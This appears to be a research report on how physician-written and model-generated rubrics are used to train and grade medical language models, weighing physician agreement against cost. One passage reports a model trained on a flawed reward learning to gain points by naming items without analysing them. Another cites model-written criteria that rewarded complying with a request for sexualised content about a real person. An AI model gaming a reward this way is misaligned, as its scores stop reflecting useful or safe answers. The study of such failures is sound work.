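| Model | Health data tasks: all 29, selected | HealthBench-Hard: all 29, selected | Chinese test: all 29, selected |
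|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.051, 0.345 | 0.000, 0.102 | 0.263, 0.418 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.279, 0.416 | 0.073, 0.196 | 0.393, 0.476 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.328, 0.445 | 0.136, 0.198 | 0.244, 0.388 |
| o3 | 0.391, 0.509 | 0.291, 0.368 | 0.445, 0.615 |
| GPT-5 | 0.486, 0.597 | 0.397, 0.429 | 0.491, 0.568 |

An irrelevant criterion harms training only when some answers meet it and others do not. Suppose a user asks for a note about a child taking amoxicillin for an ear infection. The criterion on combination therapy would reward an answer that invents a second drug.

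However, the experiment does not isolate this effect on the reward, because Yang and colleagues also put the criteria in the model's prompt. They did not train GPT-4.1, o3 or GPT-5, yet selecting criteria raised those models' scores on health data tasks by 0.11 to 0.12, because it removed irrelevant instructions from their prompts. Qwen3-32B gained 0.14, only slightly more. The smallest model may therefore have collapsed more because of a confusing prompt than because of a bad reward.

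A developer who pays a panel for general criteria also needs a reliable way to decide where each one applies. Physicians made that decision for HealthBench's consensus criteria. Here a language model made it at almost no cost, and a match of 83% was good enough to be useful.

Shared criteria can also guide a model on questions no physician has seen. Adding the relevant ones to GPT-5's prompt raised its context-awareness score from 0.23 to 0.50, but its accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.69. Such criteria can lead a model to ask for missing information, but they do not supply medical facts it lacks.

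### Work that physicians had already done

The two experts could finish validation in weeks only because HealthBench's physicians had already written the 5,000 source criteria. If each criterion took two to ten minutes to write, that earlier work would add roughly 170 to 830 physician-hours to the total.

A developer who already owns thousands of specific criteria can ignore that sum, since distilling them adds little cost. In a field without such criteria, convening a panel might be cheaper. The Irish and Dutch Delphi studies took an estimated one to one and a half hours of participants' time per item, so at that rate a panel could rate 29 ready-made statements in about 29 to 44 hours of combined time. Someone would still have to draft the statements, and might miss problems that physicians notice only when they read hundreds of conversations.

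The 29 criteria are also not full consensus criteria. Many physicians had written something similar, which implies some agreement, but nobody asked them to endorse the general wording. The two experts checked only the links between specific and general criteria. A panel voting on the sentence about combination therapy would probably have asked for a condition, such as which illnesses it applies to.

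### Criteria that three models agree on

Zhu and colleagues replaced the panel with language models. Their method, ConRub-Med, builds the criteria for each question in six steps:

1. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write 20 to 30 criteria without seeing one another's lists. They also see a reference answer if there is one.
2. Software removes empty, vague or repetitive output.
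3. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removes criteria that contain errors, contradict themselves or conflict with the reference answer. It then groups the rest by meaning.
4. Software keeps a group only if all three models contributed to it. If the models noted whether the reference answer covers the point, those notes must agree as well.
5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes the longest version in each group and keeps, rewrites or rejects it.
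6. Software keeps at most ten criteria per question and adds the two general ones on factual correctness and appropriateness.

For the man on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen, all three models would almost certainly produce a criterion requiring a warning about bleeding. If only one model produced a criterion requiring a question about whether he had already taken any ibuprofen, step 4 would delete it.

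The models produced 60 to 90 candidates per question, of which an average of 9.5 remained, not counting the two general criteria. Some candidates were dropped for lack of agreement and others because of the limit of ten per question. At least half of the questions reached that limit, so the method may have discarded some criteria on which all three models agreed.

The team prepared four sets of criteria for the same 5,166 questions, one from each model alone and one from the full process. It trained Qwen3-4B on each set with the same question order, scoring, random seed and number of passes. The table also includes three later runs that used the agreed criteria but changed the training method. The averages for the five other medical tests, which all have fixed answers, come from the published scores.

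| Training criteria and method | HealthBench-Hard | Five other medical tests | Writing | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.3 | 53.9 | 82.6 | 42.0 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 23.6 | 54.0 | 88.2 | 49.4 | 82.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 24.0 | 52.2 | 86.5 | 48.1 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 26.0 | 53.5 | 88.4 | 48.3 | 82.3 |
| Agreed by all three | 32.7 | 52.6 | 90.7 | 58.1 | 45.3 |
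| Agreed, with a penalty for wrong statements | 36.4 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 55.9 | 44.4 |
| Agreed, with the penalty and tie-breaking | 39.0 | 54.3 | 88.8 | 59.4 | 74.7 |
| Agreed, with the penalty and a different use of ties | 17.5 | 48.1 | 86.4 | 45.2 | 77.5 |

On HealthBench-Hard, the model trained with the agreed criteria scored 6.7 points higher than the one trained with the best single model's criteria. Neither grading noise nor answer length is likely to explain the gap, because repeated grading of the final model varied by only about one point and answers in all four runs had similar lengths at the same stage of training. The agreed criteria also produced ties in fewer groups (4.8%, compared with 5.9% to 9.2% for the single models' criteria), even though points that occur to three models could be ones that every answer already covers, which would produce more ties.

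The gain did not extend to the other medical tests, where Qwen3-4B trained with the agreed criteria scored within the range of the versions trained with single-model criteria and slightly below the untrained model. These tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning on questions with a known answer, so they may miss improvements in open-ended advice. Still, there is no evidence here that using criteria agreed among models improved Qwen3-4B's medical knowledge.

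Agreement may not fully explain the HealthBench-Hard gain either. A fourth model reviewed and rewrote the agreed criteria, while the single-model sets apparently had no such review. Two more runs would separate these effects. One would use a single model's criteria after the same review, and the other would use an equally large selection from all three models without requiring agreement.

### The loss in instruction following

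IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. The run with agreed criteria fell to 45.3 on this test, while all three single-model runs stayed above 80. Medical scores alone would not have revealed the drop.

Zhu and colleagues then made two changes to the method. The first gave wrong statements a negative score instead of treating them like omissions. This raised the HealthBench-Hard score to 36.4 but left instruction following at 44.4. The second applied to groups where all eight answers earned the same reward. A model compared those answers in pairs, and training favoured an answer if it won whichever one the model read first. Instruction following recovered to 74.7, still well below its starting point.

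Why the tie-breaking helped so much is unclear. It affected only 90 of 15,456 groups of answers, or 0.6%, yet instruction following rose by 30 points. Perhaps those few comparisons corrected a recurring error early, or perhaps instruction following was unstable in these runs and another random seed would have given a different result. The improvement appeared at four successive checkpoints, but all four came from one run, as the team trained each version only once.

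The agreed criteria probably contributed to the loss, since all four runs that used them ended with lower IFEval scores than all three single-model runs. With the larger Qwen3-32B, however, the score rose from 87.3 to 88.0 under the full method.

The run in the last row of the table used the same agreed criteria and penalty as the full method, but handled ties by adding a separate training objective based on the preferred answers. It scored 17.5 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 39.0 for the full method, a larger drop than worse criteria caused.

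### Two experts rate the criteria

Two medical experts also rated the criteria without knowing where they came from. Zhu and colleagues drew 24 questions at random and could build a matched pair of lists for 17 of them. One list in each pair had eight criteria from one model, and the other had eight agreed criteria, so the experts rated 136 of each kind. Each expert separately answered four yes-or-no questions about every criterion.

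| Share of criteria that passed | One model: expert A, expert B | Agreed: expert A, expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Medically valid | 98.5%, 98.5% | 100%, 100% |
| Clinically relevant | 86.8%, 86.0% | 99.3%, 99.3% |
| Contains only one requirement | 88.2%, 89.0% | 83.1%, 86.0% |
| Does not repeat another criterion | 97.8%, 93.4% | 95.6%, 90.4% |
| Passes all four checks | 76.5%, 72.8% | 79.4%, 78.7% |

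Only the difference in relevance was statistically clear. Each expert found 18 or 19 irrelevant criteria in the single-model lists and one in the agreed lists. The filter seems to work mainly by removing irrelevant criteria, because few of the single-model criteria were medically wrong. The slightly lower pass rate for containing a single requirement could be due to chance or to choosing the longest version in each group.

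The ratings are also a rare measurement of agreement on the criteria themselves rather than on grading. The two experts agreed on the clinical relevance of about 93% of the 272 criteria, with a kappa of 0.475. The published rates imply that expert A rejected 19 criteria and expert B rejected 20, but that they both rejected only 10 of the same ones. If either expert had reviewed the lists alone, about half of the deleted criteria would have been ones the other wanted to keep. Two people are too few to show whose judgment was more typical, but the result supports getting a second opinion before deleting a criterion as irrelevant.

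The experts could judge only the criteria on the lists. They did not report whether any important criteria were missing, and requiring unanimous agreement is most likely to do harm by leaving such criteria out.

### Why three models are weaker evidence than three physicians

Agreement is good evidence when the parties could easily have made different mistakes. Language models learn from much of the same text, and here all three received the same instructions and often the same reference answer. An outdated recommendation that appears on thousands of web pages could lead all three to the same mistake.

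Suppose each model gets a particular point wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together once in 8,000 cases. If half of each model's errors came from a source that misled all three, it would happen once in 40 cases. The experts found none of the 136 agreed criteria invalid, but a sample of that size cannot exclude an error rate of about 2%. At that rate, about 1,000 of the 49,046 criteria in the training set would be wrong.

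Physicians share textbooks and guidelines too, and a panel from one country can share the same habits. But physicians also see what happens to patients, and what they see varies by specialty and hospital. Panel members can also exchange reasons, as the Dutch emergency physicians did. The three models had no such exchange, so a good argument from one could not change another's list.

Requiring unanimity also removes useful criteria that are easy to overlook. If each model has an independent 50% chance of proposing such a criterion, at least one of the three will propose it seven times out of eight, but all three will do so only once in eight. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the risk of shared errors. The pancreatic cancer project handled minority criteria better by leaving them to a third doctor. A developer could do the same with models by sending physicians the criteria that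 only one or two models proposed, and accepting most of the unanimous ones after a brief check.

*RubricBench* provides evidence that models from different companies can fail in the same way. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference, covering chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Eight combinations of automatic rubric method and language model picked the better answer using criteria they generated themselves. On the safety questions they were right only 25% to 39% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. With human criteria, accuracy was 89% to 95%. In one example, a user requested sexualised content about a real person. The human criteria required a refusal, while the model's criteria checked whether the answer included all the requested details.

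The gap was large in other areas too. Seven language models chose the better answer 47% to 60% of the time with criteria they wrote themselves and 73% to 85% of the time with human criteria. Human evaluators could not make up for poor criteria either. On a sample of 100 pairs, they were 92% accurate with human criteria and 61% accurate with model-written ones.

Generating more rubrics did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when the number of rubrics per question increased from 4 to 32. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 85.3% when the number of human criteria increased from 2 to 8.

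These figures probably overstate the gap for ordinary medical questions. *RubricBench* selected difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, and it has no health category. The models also date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may write better criteria. But one of its examples has a problem that is common in medical questions, which is that the user leaves out information the answer depends on. The user asked how much 120,000 would grow in 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to ask for the rate, while the model's criteria checked the arithmetic for an assumed rate. A medical rubric with the same fault would reward an answer that gave a precise dose for a child without knowing the child's weight.

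### The comparison that nobody has run

None of these experiments compares physician-agreed criteria with single-physician criteria as rewards. Yang and colleagues changed how general the criteria were, and Zhu and colleagues measured agreement among models. For the human criteria in *RubricBench*, two people wrote lists independently, and a senior reviewer merged them and kept only the criteria with consensus. *RubricBench* did not test the original single-author lists, and it trained no models.

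Other training studies leave the same gap. Gunjal and colleagues found that models wrote better training rubrics for HealthBench questions when they could see a reference answer. This suggests that some expert input helps, but does not show how many experts should agree. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic methods. Its own method drafts five rubrics, picks the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's, then adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. After training on 1,204 HealthBench conversations, the model trained with this method scored 0.0315 higher on the physicians' criteria than a model trained with the rival method. Physicians' criteria existed for all 1,204 conversations, but no run used them as the reward.

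Automatic rubrics still differ a good deal from physicians' rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight models' answers to each HealthBench question, once with their automatic rubrics and once with the physicians' rubrics, and the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.388. They recommend that experts always review the generated criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to answering the question, but it used HealthBench's consensus criteria only as a test. Training lowered the score on that test. A flaw in the reward, already present before training, partly explains the drop. Mentioning a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Adding consensus criteria to the reward might have prevented some of the damage, but the study did not try this.

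HealthBench can supply the data for a first experiment, since most of its conversations have consensus criteria as well as criteria specific to the conversation. A developer could train one model on the specific criteria, another on the consensus criteria and a third on both, without any new physician time. The results would help with planning a tiered design, but they would not isolate the effect of physician agreement, because HealthBench's consensus criteria are also more general.

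A clean test needs two versions of the same specific criteria, one as a single physician wrote them and one after colleagues discussed and revised them. If two more physicians each spent one minute reading each criterion, 2,000 conversations with ten criteria each would take about 667 physician-hours, not counting discussion. That is roughly the number of hours Ant Group paid for in all of ClinAlign.

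The test would also have to detect a small effect. Physician editing in ClinAlign raised the HealthBench-Hard score by only 1.7 points out of 100. With 500 test conversations and three answers to each, Tkachenko and colleagues had a margin of error of about 1.1 points, not counting variation between training runs, so each version would need several runs. Another set of runs should use criteria that single physicians write for additional conversations in the same 667 hours, because a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between consensus and more conversations.

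## Dividing a fixed number of physician-hours between items and reviewers

A few projects, one of them outside medicine, have published how long their experts worked and how much they produced. A developer can use these figures to roughly estimate the tradeoff between more agreement and more conversations.

### Hours and experts in each project

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the data company Scale AI built for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. The test has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria. One expert wrote each prompt and its criteria, a second sent back comments until the draft was good enough, and a third made a final review. The work took more than 2,800 hours, which is nearly 28 hours per prompt, or 65 minutes per criterion. The experts had scientific or technical backgrounds and chose subjects they knew,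 but they were not specialists in them, so an hour of their time costs less than a physician-hour.

The project banned model-written drafts, because people who only check a draft may anchor on it. The ban probably explains much of the cost. Sharma and colleagues also found that adding brief examples to finished criteria raised the macro-F1 between model graders and people by 0.012 to 0.028, while having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by about 0.2. A developer who mainly needs better agreement in grading might therefore gain more from having an author add examples than from another reviewer.

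The table compares this project with the medical ones. An item is a prompt, case or conversation with its rubric, except in the Delphi studies, where it is a single statement. R marks reported figures and D marks derived ones.

| Project | Experts per item | Hours per item | Time per criterion | Calendar time | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COHESION, real-time Delphi | 92 finished (R) | unknown | unknown | 14 weeks (R) | 92 (R) |
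| Irish pharmacy Delphi | 30–35 (R) | 1.5 (D) | 90 min (D) | about 3 months (R) | 33 (R) |
| Dutch emergency Delphi | 20 (R) | about 1 (D) | about 60 min (D) | 17 months (R) | 92 (R) |
| HealthBench, consensus criteria | unknown | unknown | unknown | within 11 months (R) | 34 (R) |
| HealthBench, specific criteria | unknown | unknown | unknown | within 11 months (R) | about 48,500 (D) |
| HealthBench Professional | several (R) | unknown | unknown | unknown | 1,135 (R) |
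| Med Evidence Bench | 2 for most (D) | unknown | unknown | unknown | 6,411 (R) |
| *PanCanBench* | 3 (R) | unknown | unknown | unknown | 3,130 (R) |
| *MedDialogRubrics* | 3 (R) | unknown | unknown | unknown | over 60,000 (R) |
| *Case-Specific Rubrics* | 1 (R) | 0.3 (D) | 3.5 min (D) | unknown | about 15,600 (D) |
| ClinConsensus | at least 2 (R) | 14–16 (D) | 28–32 min (D) | unknown | 75,000 (R) |
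| ClinAlign | up to 5 (D) | 0.09 (D) | 16–46 s (D) | unknown | 49,000–141,000 (D) |
| ResearchRubrics | 3 (R) | 28 (D) | 65 min (D) | unknown | 2,593 (R) |

Fewer than half of the rows have any estimate of hours. In those that do, the time per criterion varies more than 300-fold, and the number of experts explains little of the variation. ClinAlign took the least time per criterion, even with as many as five physicians per item. Its physicians corrected model drafts, while those in the rows with the highest times mostly wrote from scratch or sat on large panels.

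The two Delphi studies took about as much time per statement as ResearchRubrics did per criterion. So careful writing by a few people can take as many hours as a vote by twenty or thirty, although the Delphi figures leave out the time spent drafting the statements.

### What 1,000 hours buys

If every item needs the same work, the size of a collection follows from a simple equation:

$$\text{items} = \frac{\text{total hours}}{\text{authoring hours} + \text{reviewers} \times \text{review hours}}$$

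A ClinConsensus case took 11.84 authoring hours on average and about three hours of review. For ClinAlign, the nearest thing to authoring is the three physicians' choice of the better answer, which the model needed before it could draft a rubric. If all of ClinAlign's tasks took equally long, those choices used 2.85 minutes per item, and each reviewer used 1.27 minutes, including repeat loops. A budget of 1,000 physician-hours then gives:

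| Reviewers per item | ClinConsensus-like cases | Their criteria | ClinAlign-like rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 2,500 | 21,100 |
| 1 | 67 | 2,000 | 14,600 |
| 2 | 56 | 1,700 | 11,100 |
| 4 | 42 | 1,300 | 7,600 |

The actual projects correspond to one reviewer for ClinConsensus and two for ClinAlign. Going from no reviewers to two reduces the number of ClinConsensus-like cases by a third and the number of ClinAlign-like rubrics by nearly half. The reduction is smaller for ClinConsensus-like cases because each one takes a day and a half to write, so review adds proportionally less time.

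Using a Delphi panel for every criterion is impractical. COHESION's panels rated 92 outcomes each, so HealthBench's 48,562 criteria would need 528 panels of that kind. A single panel that spent 14 weeks on each set of 92 criteria would take about 142 years. If all 528 panels ran at once with 111 people each, they would need more than 58,000 participants.

The number of hours is more realistic than the number of panelists. At the Dutch study's rate of about an hour per item, the panels would take roughly 49,000 hours, compared with 35,000 to 40,000 for ClinConsensus. The main obstacles are recruiting the panelists and waiting for their replies.

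### How much a majority corrects

The argument for more reviewers is that people make different mistakes, so a vote can cancel them. If each of $2N+1$ physicians errs independently with probability $e$, the majority is wrong with probability

$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \binom{2N+1}{i}\, e^{\,2N+1-i}\,(1-e)^{i}$$

where $i$ is the number of physicians who are right. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, use the same formula, written in terms of accuracy. With an error rate of 20%, three physicians outvote the truth when exactly two are wrong (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%) or all three are (0.8%), which makes 10.4%. Five physicians bring it down to 5.8%.

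Like language models, physicians share sources, so their errors are not independent. Suppose each is still wrong 20% of the time, but half of those errors come from a source that misleads everyone. The whole panel is then wrong in 10% of cases, and voting can reduce only the other errors.

| Physicians voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
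| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 10.4% |

When physicians share errors, most of the achievable gain comes from the first two extra physicians, and no panel of this kind can get below 10%. Nobody has measured what share of physicians' errors in writing criteria is common to all of them, so the figure of one half is only an illustration. The share is probably lower for a panel drawn from several countries or specialties, and higher for reviewers who all start from one model draft.

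The formula also assumes equally good voters. Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, consider three people whose accuracies are $p-d$, $p$ and $p+d$. Their majority is right with probability

$$q = 3p^2 - 2p^3 - d^2 + 2pd^2$$

If a liver specialist is right about a liver question 95% of the time and two colleagues are right 80% and 65% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right 91% of the time, less often than the specialist alone. When the second-best physician is right 80% of the time, voting stops helping once the best is right more than about 90% of the time. For a technical criterion, finding the right author can therefore matter more than adding reviewers.

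A criterion about a matter of preference, such as how much reassurance to give, cannot be checked against a textbook, but it can be considered wrong if it does not match what most physicians would want. A larger panel estimates that preference more reliably, although it would not correct for a habit shared across the profession.

### New items or repeated labels

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar budget problem for decades. A label is the answer attached to a training or test item, such as that a photograph contains a dog. Labelers make mistakes, so a project can pay several people to label each photograph, or pay for only one label per photograph and cover more photographs.

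Sheng and colleagues found that labelling new examples sometimes helped more than relabelling old ones, and sometimes helped less. They randomly flipped some of the correct labels in twelve standard data sets and trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier. On a data set about mushrooms, with new items free and 80% of labels right, a learner that started with 50 examples gained more from new ones. With only 60% right and 100 examples to start with, relabelling the old ones helped more. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, also found that relabelling handwritten digits mattered more as they added more noise.

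How best to divide the hours also depends on the cost of a new item. When Sheng and colleagues set that cost at three times the cost of a label, and labels were right 60% of the time, taking the majority of five labels per item beat using single labels on eleven of twelve data sets and tied on the other. ClinConsensus is similar, because each case costs about four times as much to write as to review. ClinAlign's questions, by contrast, cost almost nothing because they came from existing chatbot records.

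A later paper, *Learning From Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017), is more favourable to single labels. It derives a limit on how far a trained classifier can fall short of the best possible one. When the total budget is large and unlabelled items are nearly free, this limit is lowest with one label per item if labellers are right at least 82.5% of the time. At the 80% accuracy assumed above, it is slightly lower with three labels. But the limit describes only the worst case, and in the paper's image experiments single labels did better even when labellers were much less accurate.

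Those results depend on an algorithm that compares each person's labels with the trained model's predictions and gives less weight to unreliable people. With a more conventional method, several labels per image worked better in one of those experiments. Rubric training would need a similar way to spot an unreliable author, and none of the medical projects described here has reported one.

For testing rather than training, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that one label per item is best for finding the better of two yes-or-no classifiers, if the labeling budget is large enough. A label that is right with probability $q$ preserves a fraction $2q-1$ of the true gap between the classifiers. Labels that are 80% accurate therefore preserve 60% of the gap, and taking the majority of three raises this to 79%, an improvement by a factor of 1.32. Random noise shrinks with the square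 root of the number of items, so spreading the same labels over three times as many items gives a larger improvement, by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73.

Their theorem does not apply when items are expensive, when the project needs the exact accuracy of one classifier, or when label errors favour the worse classifier. In that last case, extra single labels can increase the statistical confidence that the worse classifier is better. Voting does not help if the reviewers of each item are either all right or all wrong.

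### Putting errors and costs together

Dorner and Hardt's comparison suggests a rough yardstick for a rubric collection, the number of items times $(2q-1)^2$. Applied to the 1,000-hour budget, with the author or the model's draft as one vote and an error rate of 20%, it gives the following values relative to no review:

| Extra reviewers | ClinConsensus-like, independent errors | ClinConsensus-like, half shared | ClinAlign-like, independent errors | ClinAlign-like, half shared |
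|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Using two reviewers improves the ClinConsensus-like collection, which takes more physician-hours per item, by 16% if the reviewers' errors are independent, but does not improve it if half the errors are shared. For the collection that takes fewer hours per item, adding items is better in both cases. At an independent error rate of 10%, using two reviewers would make even the ClinConsensus-like collection slightly worse (0.92). The true rate may well be that low, since reviewers of the Japanese HealthBench adaptation objected to only about 7% of criteria.

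This is a yardstick for comparing models, and its assumptions fit rubric training only in part:

| Assumption behind single labelling | Does it hold for medical criteria? |
|---|---|
| New items are nearly free | Yes for stored chatbot questions, no for cases that physicians write |
| People's errors are independent | Only partly, because of shared training, guidelines and drafts |
| The answer is yes or no | Yes for keeping or deleting a criterion, no for noticing a missing one |
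| All errors cost the same | No, because some criteria concern life-threatening mistakes |

Because a wrong criterion causes every answer to its prompt to be misjudged, authors' errors could cancel only across rubrics. A training run with 2,000 prompts and eight answers to each computes 16,000 rewards but has only 2,000 separate rubrics.

That alone does not overturn the case for single labels, because a wrongly labelled photograph also misleads a classifier every time it appears in training. The prompt, not the answer, is the counterpart of the photograph, so a developer can still benefit from having more prompts. If one physician writes that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and nine others write correct criteria for similar questions, the model will probably learn the right advice.

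Errors don't cancel in two situations. If physicians share a mistaken belief, the error recurs in the other nine prompts, and if a subject comes up only once, no other prompt can correct an error about it. Adding single-author items therefore protects well against one physician's slips on common subjects, but poorly against the profession's blind spots or an error about a rare drug.

### Spreading the cost over many prompts

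The calculations so far treat every criterion as if it served one prompt. If agreement on a criterion takes $C$ hours and the criterion serves $n$ prompts, agreement takes $C/n$ hours per use. At the Dutch panel's rate of an hour per item, that is 20 seconds per use for HealthBench's average consensus criterion, which has about 180 uses, and roughly one second for ClinAlign's average principle, which has about 3,250. A criterion written for a single conversation takes the full hour.

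Zheng and colleagues report that about 60% of the 75,000 criterion instances in ClinConsensus belong to criteria that appear in at most 20 cases. The other 30,000 instances must come from fewer than 1,430 distinct criteria, which a panel could settle in about 1,430 hours. Settling the 31,500 criteria that occur only once would take 31,500 hours and cover about the same number of instances.

Whether agreement is worth its cost also depends on what else the hours could buy. It pays when

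$$n \times \Delta \times L > C \times v$$

Here $\Delta$ is the amount by which agreement lowers the chance that the criterion is wrong, and $v$ is the number of new criterion uses that an hour would otherwise produce. $L$ is the damage from one wrong use relative to the benefit of one new correct use.

Take a general criterion such as "asks for any missing information needed to give a safe dose". Suppose that a single author would get its wording wrong 10% of the time and a panel 3% of the time, so $\Delta$ is 0.07. Let the panel take one hour in total and let $L$ be 1, which is cautious, because a wrong criterion does harm as well as failing to help. The number of prompts needed to justify the panel is then $v/0.07$:

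| Other use of the hour | New criterion uses per hour | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing cases and criteria, as in ClinConsensus | about 2 | about 29 |
| Writing rubrics for notes, as in *Case-Specific Rubrics* | about 17 | about 240 |
| Editing model drafts, as in ClinAlign | 78–222 | 1,100–3,200 |

HealthBench's average consensus criterion would pass only the lowest of these thresholds, while ClinAlign's average principle would narrowly pass the highest. The less physician time new criteria take, the more widely a criterion must apply before a panel is the better use of that time. However, a developer can raise $n$ by attaching an agreed criterion to every new conversation it fits.

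### A rare but dangerous interaction

Without $L$, the formula gives a very different answer for rare dangers. Suppose a woman who takes methotrexate once a week for arthritis asks whether she can start trimethoprim, an antibiotic, for a bladder infection. Both drugs interfere with folate, and together they can stop the bone marrow from making blood cells. A criterion that requires the reply to warn against the combination might serve one prompt in the whole collection, so reuse alone would not justify spending an hour on it.

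With the same $\Delta$ of 0.07, a one-hour panel would be a better use of physician time than ClinConsensus-style writing if a wrong criterion here did more than 29 times as much harm as an ordinary new criterion does good. Many physicians would accept that ratio for a potentially fatal mistake. Compared with ClinAlign-style editing, the ratio would have to be at least 1,100, which is harder to defend.

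A panel could also be the wrong remedy, because a vote tends to miss what most of the voters overlook. If only 40% of physicians would recognise the interaction, a majority vote among three would be right 35% of the time, and among five, 32%. Discussion would help only if someone on the panel knew the interaction and spoke up.

A pharmacist with an interaction database might answer the question in five minutes. If that lowered the chance of error from 60% to 5%, the check would be worthwhile in a ClinConsensus-like project even for a criterion of ordinary importance. In a ClinAlign-like project, it would be worthwhile if the error did 12 to 34 times as much harm as an ordinary criterion does good, which is easy to accept for a drug combination that can kill.

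Such a check would also address a known weakness of the models. The 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested averaged 17.8% on questions about drug interactions and contraindications, compared with 36.5% on extracting information from clinical documents. Both figures use the benchmark's thresholded score.

Developers can find these cases without checking everything. When Sheng and colleagues chose items to relabel by how uncertain the labels and the model were, average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when they spread the extra labels evenly. A rubric project could also consider possible harm when choosing which criteria get a second reading. ResearchRubrics already gives its largest negative weights, −4 and −5, to errors that make an answer harmful or invalidate its reasoning, and a project could use such weights to choose. Checking 5% of 10,000 criteria for five minutes each would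 take about 42 hours.

Using the written criteria to choose what the pharmacist checks would still miss any drug interaction the author never thought of, so the check should start from the drugs named in the conversation. Software can list those drugs for every prompt before a physician writes any criteria.
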